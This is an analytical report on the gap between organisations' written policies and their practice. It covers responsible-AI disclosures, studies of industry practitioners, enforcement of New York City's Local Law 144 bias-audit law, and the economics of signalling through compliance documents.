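In most of the cases where a policy changed conduct, someone the managers couldn't ignore was watching the conduct itself. For buybacks, this was an independent board, and later any investor who read the monthly figures. For factories, it was the environmental regulator. Inspection also depends on whether the inspector reports honestly, which an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, tested.

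Where policies changed practice, somebody inside the organisation also had the job of making them work and enough standing to do it. This was true of the task forces Kalev and colleagues studied and, eventually, of the budgeting staff in Tilcsik's agency. Miner's head of compliance lacked that standing and described having to "encourage" colleagues whose concerns were "strictly financial". Managers' interests also mattered. Chief executives neglected buybacks that would have reduced their control over cash, while Edible's managers expected to gain from keeping their promises.

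None of these conditions is enough on its own to make a company carry out its policies, and some companies carried theirs out with one condition missing. HighFinance, a bank, could have hidden its conduct but carried out its policies anyway, because its managers saw them as part of the company's identity. Silicon's conduct was fairly visible, but the company still muddled through.

Nearly all of these organisations faced outside demand, so it does not distinguish the policies that changed practice from those that stayed symbolic. Bromley and colleagues found the same among charities. None of the researchers tested whether original wording helps. A company that copied its policy but gave a respected programmer the power to enforce it would meet more of the conditions than one with a carefully written policy and nobody in charge of enforcing it.

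Most of this evidence comes from large organisations. In the forty-person software company, the director who signs the AI policy may also be the person it inconveniences most, and there may be no independent board to ask about the policy.

### Strict rules and the goals behind them

An organization can put a policy into practice and still not achieve the policy's goal. Nestlé, for example, made substantial efforts to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers, including local training. Many years later, according to *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, these efforts had not substantially reduced child labour on the farms.

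Wijen describes a trade-off in which strict uniform rules improve compliance but may take an organisation further from its goal. Organisations that adopt a standard may lack the attention, motivation or knowledge to comply. Strict rules, backed by incentives and advice, address these obstacles fairly directly. Wijen also notes that voluntary standards perform better alongside other arrangements, such as legislation.

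In a reply to Wijen, Haack and Schoeneborn object to the term "means–ends decoupling". They argue that a policy that fails is a technical problem of effectiveness, while decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense is about legitimacy. This objection is mainly theoretical, and the farms have the same problem whichever term is used. Their other objection matters more in practice. Wijen treats the goal as fixed, but companies and their critics often work out what they want while arguing about it, so a policy that begins as a symbol may lead to better goals as well as better conduct. If so, strict enforcement at the start could end that process too early. Short and Toffel's result on threats gives this some support, although their result on surveillance shows that leaving companies alone doesn't work either.

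*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* compares two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company, looking for companies that had narrowed the second gap. It draws on 81 interviews with managers and 70 reports, news articles and web pages. Managers at all four companies named regulation as the strongest outside pressure, so differences in pressure were unlikely to explain the results. For CSR initiatives that the companies had carried out, the researchers then checked whether managers and the intended beneficiaries, such as local communities, thought the initiatives had worked.

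The water utility and one of the mining companies did well. They studied what was happening at particular sites and adapted their practices accordingly, an approach the researchers call experimental. The tobacco company and the other mining company gathered information from across the business and used it to standardize practices, and their initiatives more often missed their goals. The experimental companies had also involved more of their staff in CSR and were more confident that it would benefit the business.

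The study covered four companies, so other differences between them could explain the result, and it relied on perceived rather than measured success. The researchers also accept that consistency may help a company limit its worst effects. A rule against dumping toxic waste, for instance, needs little local variation.

Together with the work of Crilly and colleagues, these results look like an example of Wijen's trade-off. Crilly and colleagues rated companies on how consistently they carried out their policies across the business, and Edible, which did well, applied the same standards in all its units. The later study measured whether policies achieved their goals, and the companies that aimed for consistency did worse. No company appears to have been measured on both scales, so a company might still do well on both, perhaps by fixing a few rules everywhere and letting sites adapt the rest.

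The researchers acknowledge that adaptation makes outside monitoring harder. If two mines owned by the same company follow different procedures, an inspector has to learn a good deal about both before deciding whether one has adapted the policy or stopped following it.

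## What companies say and do about responsible AI

Responsible AI is the usual business term for efforts to keep AI systems fair, safe, private and accountable. Outsiders who want to know how a company governs its AI usually have to start with what it publishes. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) compares the disclosures of 2,972 companies in 11 industries. The two organizations collect the data mainly to help investors compare companies.

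| What the company disclosed | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A way to trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
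| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A register of the AI models it uses | 2.7% |

The share of companies with a framework is one in ten in the UN Innovation Network's launch notice, *Responsible AI in practice*, but 28.7% in one graphic in the full report. The graphic is probably wrong, because the text beside it gives the share without a framework as nearly nine in ten.

### What a missing disclosure means

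The researchers gathered companies' annual reports, sustainability reports, privacy policies and web pages, then had a language model use them to fill in a questionnaire about each company. The model could enter an answer only if a document stated it explicitly. Anything that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries, but nobody inspected the companies.

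This process found no AI impact assessment for 72% of companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction", but an article on the Thomson Reuters website stated that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". Fowler's (2026) article on earlier data from the same project has the same problem in its title, *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*. Those data come from comparing some published statements with others, so they can't show a gap between policy and practice.

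Companies have good reasons to publish an AI strategy but few to tell investors about an internal register of models, even an excellent one. EU law requires DPIAs for high-risk uses of personal data but does not require companies to publish them, so more companies have probably done one than the 18% that reported it. The fall from 43.7% to 2.7% in the table therefore partly reflects what companies choose to announce. The higher figures may also mislead, because a company can publish a strategy and not act on it, as Westphal and Zajac found with buyback plans.

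Companies that disclosed one control tended to disclose others. Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, 28.7% also reported a human-oversight policy. Among the remaining companies, the share was about 6%, based on the published totals. Careful companies may adopt both controls, or some companies may publish more about everything. Size could explain part of the pattern, because 16.4% of companies worth at least $50 billion reported independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of those worth less than $2 billion.

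Among companies that named a framework, 53% named the EU's AI Act, although nearly half of those companies operate outside the EU. Only 12% named the NIST framework and 10% an ISO/IEC standard. The binding law seems to have spread further than the voluntary texts that many templates draw on. However, a company that says it adheres to a law promises less than one that adopts a voluntary standard, because it may be legally required to comply.

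Some company rules on AI do not appear in any public document. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025), Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed managers at 11 software organisations in Europe and India about their rules on chatbots. Three of the organisations had a formal policy document. Most told staff the rules in person, by email or in a company-wide announcement, sometimes in a single line such as "do not share confidential information". Managers at smaller companies said this worked well, and one said their company had too few lawyers to write anything longer.

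Two companies put their rules into the chatbot's interface because they expected developers to overlook a file on the intranet. Another blocked outside chatbots with a firewall and repeated its training every six months. Some companies wanted access to employees' prompts in case they needed them later, but did not actively check them against the policy. These are managers' accounts of their own companies, and Khojah and colleagues did not ask the developers whether they followed the rules.

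### Six years of research inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers questioned or worked with people who build AI in companies.

Practitioners' awareness of AI ethics has clearly grown. In the early studies, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies could usually explain why both mattered. Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who also saw a shift toward treating AI ethics as important.

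Procedures have also changed. In early studies, developers often did not test whether their systems treated groups of people differently, or found a bias "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 more often describe established fairness tests, specialised jobs and internal review. At some companies, good documentation now counts toward employees' performance targets.

Use of ready-made tools has also increased. Earlier research found that developers rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but by 2024 Madaio and colleagues found data scientists and product managers adapting checklist items and fitting them into their existing tools and routines. A shared document can evidently become part of the work if its users are free to change it.

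Training has not kept up, and more than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including those responsible for responsible AI, often lack the necessary expertise. Some developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant, then cited the results as evidence that their model was fair. Others removed people's sex from the data and assumed that this removed the bias, although a model can often infer sex from other information. Generative AI has made the problem harder, because staff have to decide what a "fair" answer is when a system can write almost anything.

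More than 120 papers report that companies give responsible AI less priority than building and releasing products. Testers often work to deadlines and budgets that product teams set, so they have time only for superficial checks. Startups have the most difficulty getting support for such work.

The third common complaint, in more than 100 papers, is that policies and tools are too general for daily use. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed tools tailored to a particular application, industry or stage of development. A survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe found that companies still struggled to apply guidelines from the major technology firms, largely because the guidelines were not tied to particular stages of development. Some researchers have responded by designing tools with the people who will use them. Bogucka and colleagues developed an impact assessment template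 with AI developers and compliance specialists, who found that it matched the AI Act's requirements and was practical to use.

These counts show how often researchers reported a problem, not how many companies have it. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees who complain about a lack of time are probably right, but those who say that their company tests every model for bias may be describing the official procedure rather than what staff actually do.

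The reviewers' ties to industry also matter. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft developed one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use they count as progress. Still, their account is fairly critical of companies, and such ties may help researchers get access to staff. The gaps in coverage seem more serious. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and few dealt with generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside the leading AI developers.

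Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's work on employment discrimination law and suggest that similar symbolic compliance "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises, often because they had no time to do more. But the prospect of regulation also helped them get staff, money and internal rules.

### Product managers and the decision to release

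*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026) studied product managers, who might be expected to put a policy into effect. They decide what a software team should work on and prepare the product for release. In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists described product managers as gatekeepers who could stop an ethical problem or let it through.

Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management roles, mostly in the US, the UK and Canada. The interviewees saw their job as upholding standards that senior managers had set, which the researchers call being a guardrail, and did not regard themselves as gatekeepers. Many assumed that someone else dealt with the ethical questions. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This is a clear example of Meyer and Rowan's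 logic of confidence. If engineers rely on the product manager and the product manager relies on more senior staff, a problem can pass through the whole company without anyone deciding that it is acceptable.

Pay and promotion worked against the policies. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", meaning releasing products. In the survey, 77% said that they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsibility looks like, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives.

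About 80% of respondents had nevertheless adopted at least one responsible practice. The most common was protecting data privacy, at 46.9%. Only 25.4% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Many of the more common practices did not require permission or delay the release.

Smith and colleagues then looked at whether managers did more where the company had a policy on generative AI. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

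odds = p / (1 − p)

After adjusting for company size and industry, the odds of doing adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high among respondents whose companies had a policy. The ratio between the percentages of managers who did it would be smaller. For example, if 3% of managers without a policy did such testing, their odds would be 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.447, or about 31% of managers with a policy, which is ten times the percentage without one. The gap between the two ratios is wider for common practices. Managers whose companies had principles had 7.06 times the odds of taking ethics training. If 20% of managers without company principles took the training, those odds would imply that 64% of managers with them did, only about three times the percentage.

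The association is still strong, and it is some evidence that AI policies make a difference. But the policy may not be the cause. A company that takes AI risks seriously might both write a policy and pay for testing, and another might write its policy only after testing had become routine. Respondents also reported both their company's rules and their own conduct, so those who wanted to appear responsible could have exaggerated both. Among the eight practices, the association was weakest for audits of AI tools, where the odds were only 2.20 times as high with a policy.

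Clear incentives had a statistically significant association with six practices, including audits and bias tests, but not with the others, which were privacy protection and transparency measures such as documentation. This fits the interviews. A manager can read a supplier's terms of service alone, but an audit takes other people's time and so needs support from someone senior.

One company had built its policy into employees' work. Employees had to request data through a tool that recorded where the data came from and under what licence. Each approved request received a number that went into the product's record, where security or compliance staff could look it up. A manager there would have had trouble releasing a product without following the policy.

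The study has weaknesses besides self-reporting. Only about half of the survey respondents chose "product manager" as the best description of their role, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Google funded the research, and a large technology company in California distributed the call for interviewees, on the understanding that it would not see the data. People who volunteer to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues.

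### Whether "gap" is the right word

All of this research describes a company as having a principle and then either acting on it or not. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that this is misleading, because people work out what a principle means while dealing with a particular dataset or user, and so have no finished commitment beforehand to carry out or neglect.

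The researchers interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems to combat human trafficking, in settings including law enforcement, research, business and survivor support. They chose this field because people in it are strongly committed to a social purpose, which makes commercial pressure a less obvious explanation for what goes wrong.

Privacy meant different things to two of the interviewees. One, whose organisation ran a chatbot for people who might be victims, assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot had no accounts, did not collect internet addresses, and had a button for leaving quickly. The other, an investigator, was careful to protect the data they held but thought that privacy should not stand in the way of finding exploited people. Both could sincerely sign a policy that says "we protect personal data" and believe they were following it, so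 an outsider who compared their policies would see no difference.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four stages at which an ethical concern can disappear.

| Stage | What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing it | Nobody sees it as an ethical problem | Someone who searched visa and travel records for signs of trafficking had little to say about the risk of profiling people by nationality |
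| Weighing it | Another aim takes priority | A developer of supply-chain software said that the business still had to "drive revenue first" |
| Acting on it | Staff lack money or authority, or leave it to others | A developer on a fellowship could not afford to spend time with the people the tool was for |
| Building it in | The system includes only part of it, or falls out of use | Some tools ended when the staff who ran them left |

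Distinguishing the stages is more useful than complaining about a general gap, because each stage needs a different remedy. Ethics training might help someone notice a risk of profiling, but it would not have paid for the fieldwork the fellowship developer wanted to do. The supply-chain example also shows that commercial pressure persisted even in this field.

*Responsible AI* (2026) attributes the gap between what companies say and do partly to people mistakenly treating value and responsibility as a trade-off they can optimise, when the tension between them needs continual management.

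These arguments work better against broad principles than against definite rules. It may be unclear what "respect privacy" requires of a trafficking investigator, but if a policy requires a person to review every output before release, there is a definite answer to whether someone did. Do-Ngoc and Carmel object mainly to the idea of a single gap, and their four stages leave room for several. They relied on what people told them and did not observe the systems or speak to survivors, so their study is better evidence of how concerns get lost than of how often.

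One of their cases shows a gap in most governance documents, which don't record the options a team rejected. A team building a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation considered collecting photographs to help tell apart workers with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the team decided against photographs because they could put workers at risk. Someone inspecting the finished tool could not tell whether the team had left photographs out deliberately or overlooked them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend recording which options a team rejected and why.

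### Decoupling or slow implementation

The disclosures of the 2,972 companies can show, at most, that a rule exists. Several studies in the review by Deng and colleagues give better evidence of decoupling. In finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, they found companies that had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it, and the tests remained improvised. The studies do not establish whether anyone intended this gap between policy and practice. Managers may have sincerely wanted the tests and not known how little was happening, like the head office of Technic, the multinational in the study by Crilly and colleagues.

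The developers who ran every fairness measure without understanding the results had a different problem. They used the tool, perhaps exactly as company policy required, but were no better informed about whether the model was fair. This is means–ends decoupling, and enforcing the policy more strictly would probably produce more test results without helping developers understand them.

The move from improvised to routine fairness testing looks more like slow implementation than decoupling. A researcher who visited an AI company in 2020 and found principles but no procedures could reasonably have reported decoupling, as some did. By 2024 the same company might have had procedures too. But the studies mostly cover different companies, so they can't show how many of the early cases later added procedures.

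Shortages of time, staff and training are harder to classify as temporary or lasting. Complaints about them run from 2019 to 2025, which suggests they are more than early difficulties. But some of the shortage is new, because generative AI spread widely in the middle of this period, and people who had learned to test a system for approving loans had to start again with one that writes free text.

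Incentives are easier to judge because a company can change its promotion criteria without waiting for better tools or research. If it publishes principles but for years promotes people only for releasing products, slow implementation becomes an unconvincing explanation. Smith and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell how long the companies' principles and incentives had been in conflict.

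## New York City's bias-audit law: what mandated disclosure produced

Most companies can choose what to publish about their AI, but New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, made bias audits compulsory for software that employers use in deciding whom to hire or promote. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial AI systems. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

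### What an employer has to publish

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check each year how the tool treats men and women and people of different races and ethnicities. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law does not say whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job advertisement. The paper also notes that a candidate can ask for a human review instead, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

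The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

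US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Anti-discrimination laws give employers a reason not to publish their audit results. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use a low ratio on a company's website as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a single violation of the city's law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a federal discrimination case can cost much more.

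### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, for example by a recruiter.

Two employers can therefore use the same software while the law covers only one of them. A company needs an audit if its recruiters give a candidate's score even slightly more weight than the interview, but not if they weigh the two equally. Outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give the score, so in practice the employer decides whether it is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

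### A search of 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

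This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation and list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The verdicts in the table follow from the duties described above.

| Why a searcher might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if that decision is wrong |
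| It uses a covered tool but has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit done and decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be easy to find |

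The researchers also surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but outsiders could not check. One company said it complied by choosing not to use such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. A search for audit reports would have missed this change in practice.

Some of the published documents were confusing. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law did not cover its tool. Other employers told candidates they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt a tool from the law.

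The 5% figure is weak evidence about shops or warehouses because most of the employers sampled had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits, which probably raised the rate. On the other hand, the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The results in the published reports looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool.

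Selective publication can make low ratios look much rarer than they are. Suppose 100 tools are audited and half have a low ratio. If nine in ten of the employers with low ratios kept their reports private and all the others published, the public would see 55 reports, of which only five, or one in eleven, contained a low ratio.

### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, examined the quality of the audits. They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had one.

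Many audits left out a good part of the applicants. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Auditors exclude such people from the impact ratio. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how high or low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. With *x* unknown applicants, the limits on that group's selection rate are:

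lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose 50 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 0.27, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If they all advanced instead, the rate would be 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio would be 1.2. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a serious disadvantage for women or an advantage.

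On this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These figures don't measure how many tools are biased, but they suggest that a ratio slightly above 0.8 is weak reassurance when a lot of data is missing.

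The law lets auditors use test data if there are too few records of real applicants. Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data, and another 9% did not make clear what data they used. One audit gave invented applicants scores from a random-number generator. Random scores differ little between groups, and they are not evidence of how the tool would score real people.

Auditors may also pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues think it likely that the reports JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the supplier HireVue included results from the same analyses, although they could not establish why the numbers matched. Earlier sections described companies that copied a code of ethics or an AI policy. Sharing test results, as these employers may have done, matters more because employers can set different cut-off scores for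 the same tool, so a candidate who reads a pooled audit can't tell how the tool works at the company where they are applying.

The median causes a similar problem. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. The employer, however, interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 14 men and 6 women. The selection rates are then 0.14 and 0.06, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.43. An auditor who follows the rules exactly would still report a ratio of 1, because the rules measure selection at the median and not at the cutoff where the tool affects who gets the job.

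Even so, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 counts individual ratios, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits. Gerchick and colleagues also had a much larger and later collection. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, since auditors can exclude only groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and a group above that threshold can still be very small.

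Some audits did break the rules. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. For 25 reports from 2023, they found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, and some may have skipped the annual audit.

### The city's inspection and the state's

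The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a report in December 2025 on how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

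Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Their employer, DCI Consulting, has an interest in how the public sees the law, because it sells bias audits and conducted the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. No court or agency has ruled on the 17 cases, and one company may account for more than one of them.

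Much like the companies it was inspecting, the department had controls on paper that it did not apply. It had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement with the city's technology office for expert help, but it used neither when deciding whether a company had complied.

The choice of companies was also a problem, because the department took the 32 from Cornell and ACLU lists of employers that had published audits. Reviewing these companies could reveal poor audits but not employers that had ignored the law altogether. The higher count of 17 therefore doesn't cover the much larger group of employers that published nothing.

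For those employers, the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line by calling with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Fixing the line will help, but perhaps not much, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that a covered tool was involved.

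The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But because most test calls were misdirected and every missing audit could have had an innocent explanation, it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

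Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked further. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to start investigations on its own, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows this and the department rarely did it. The city has at least accepted that the department can question employers and ask to see their systems.

### Enforcement in 2026

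The department has changed a good deal since the period the Comptroller examined. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November notice to the law firm's clients, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an article on an October City Council hearing.

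It isn't clear that any of this has yet led to penalties under Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warned employers in August not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk, which suggests enforcement was still quiet. Law firms have a commercial reason to predict a crackdown, because worried employers hire lawyers. A fine would be better evidence, as would a count of employers with no published audit that the department had investigated.

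### The city's list of its own AI tools

A 2023 audit by the Comptroller found that the city's governance of its own agencies' AI was incomplete and ad hoc, and made three recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Comptroller's follow-up report on 27 August 2026 found that the city had only partly implemented each one. The city still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

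The city also had no complete inventory of its AI tools. According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026), it relies on agencies to report which tools they use, and some risk assessments are voluntary. An agency is therefore in much the same position as an employer under Local Law 144, particularly since the city has not settled on a definition of AI. If an agency leaves a tool off the list, an outsider can't tell whether the agency forgot it, hid it or did not think it counted as AI.

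The city's technology office responded that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. The record could reflect more careful reporting or more use of AI, and without an independent count nobody knows what share of the city's tools the report lists. The law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. In July the city said work was going ahead and the budget included six posts, but it had announced nothing further by the time of the Comptroller's report.

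### Broken rules and inadequate rules

Local Law 144 suffers from both kinds of decoupling, and they call for different remedies.

| What went wrong | Type of decoupling | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers with covered tools published no audit, or left out required facts | Policy–practice | Investigations and fines |
| The department did not use its own workbook | Policy–practice | Supervision of its staff |
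| Auditors used pooled data or the median, as the rules allow | Means–ends | New rules on data and measures |
| An employer can keep using a tool with a low ratio | Means–ends | A pass mark, or a duty to respond to the result |

The city's inventory is harder to classify. An agency that omits a tool it has to report is a case of policy–practice decoupling, but if every agency reports exactly what it must and the list still leaves out important systems, the definition of what must be reported is at fault. Skipping a voluntary risk assessment fits neither type, because it breaks no rule.

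Stricter enforcement alone would produce more audits of the same kind, with impact ratios that leave out some applicants and use unrealistic cut-off scores. Suppliers would probably sell more pooled reports. More publication would at least reduce the bias that arises when only employers with good results publish. Job seekers would still have trouble using the information. None of the reports Wright and colleagues read explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and none could show whether the human recruiters were any fairer.

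Both groups of researchers want to change the law. Wright and colleagues would have it cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. A missing audit would then be much stronger evidence of a violation. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and want auditors to report how much the missing data could change the results. These changes would make the documents more uniform and easier to check. Setting a pass mark would be riskier, because an employer or auditor could choose data that lets a tool pass.

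Illinois and Connecticut have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they have published anything. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives employers a reason to test, but it could also lead judges to defer to employers, as Edelman found in older employment cases, unless the judges ask what the tests measured.

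Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that employers have to ask what their tools do and whether they need them. The company that kept such tools out of its New York hiring may have done this. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. To measure discrimination in hiring, the study would also have to include the applicants the tools rejected.

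## Certificates and auditors when documents are cheap to produce

A hospital that asks a software supplier for its AI policy wants to learn how the supplier works. It can learn this from the policy only if a supplier that doesn't do what the policy describes would find it hard to produce the same document.

### What it costs to fake a document

As an invented example, suppose appearing compliant is worth 100 to a supplier, mostly in contracts won, and real practice (testing, reviews, staff time) costs 50. A supplier that has the documents but not the practice has a 15% chance of being caught and paying a penalty of 200, an expected cost of 30.

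A supplier that does the work can document it for 20, because it mainly has to collect existing test logs and minutes. A supplier that doesn't do the work has to make them up, with minutes that name people who worked there at the time, tests that include a few believable failures, and dates that agree. Suppose this costs 80. The table compares these costs with a case in which a language model drafts either supplier's documents for 2.

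| | Supplier that does the work | Supplier that has only the paper |
|---|---|---|
| An honest document costs 20 and a faked one 80 | 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 | 100 − 80 − 30 = −10 |
| Either document costs 2 | 100 − 50 − 2 = 48 | 100 − 2 − 30 = 68 |

In the first row, only suppliers that do the work gain from producing the document, so a hospital that receives one can infer that the work was done. Economists call such a document a signal. Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people earn degrees more easily. In the second row, every supplier can afford the document, and skipping the work is most profitable.

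It is the difference between the two drafting costs that makes the document informative. Honesty pays better than faking when

cost of faking − cost of honest document + expected penalty > cost of real practice

With the first set of costs, the left side is 80 − 20 + 30 = 90, well above 50. With the second, it is only 30. Faking becomes equally attractive only when the difference between the drafting costs shrinks from 60 to 20, so AI drafting does no harm of this kind if fakes stay sufficiently harder to produce. Making the document expensive for everybody doesn't help. If both versions cost 80, the honest supplier loses 30 and the faker loses 10. A long form that takes every company the same effort adds work without helping the hospital tell the two kinds of supplier apart.

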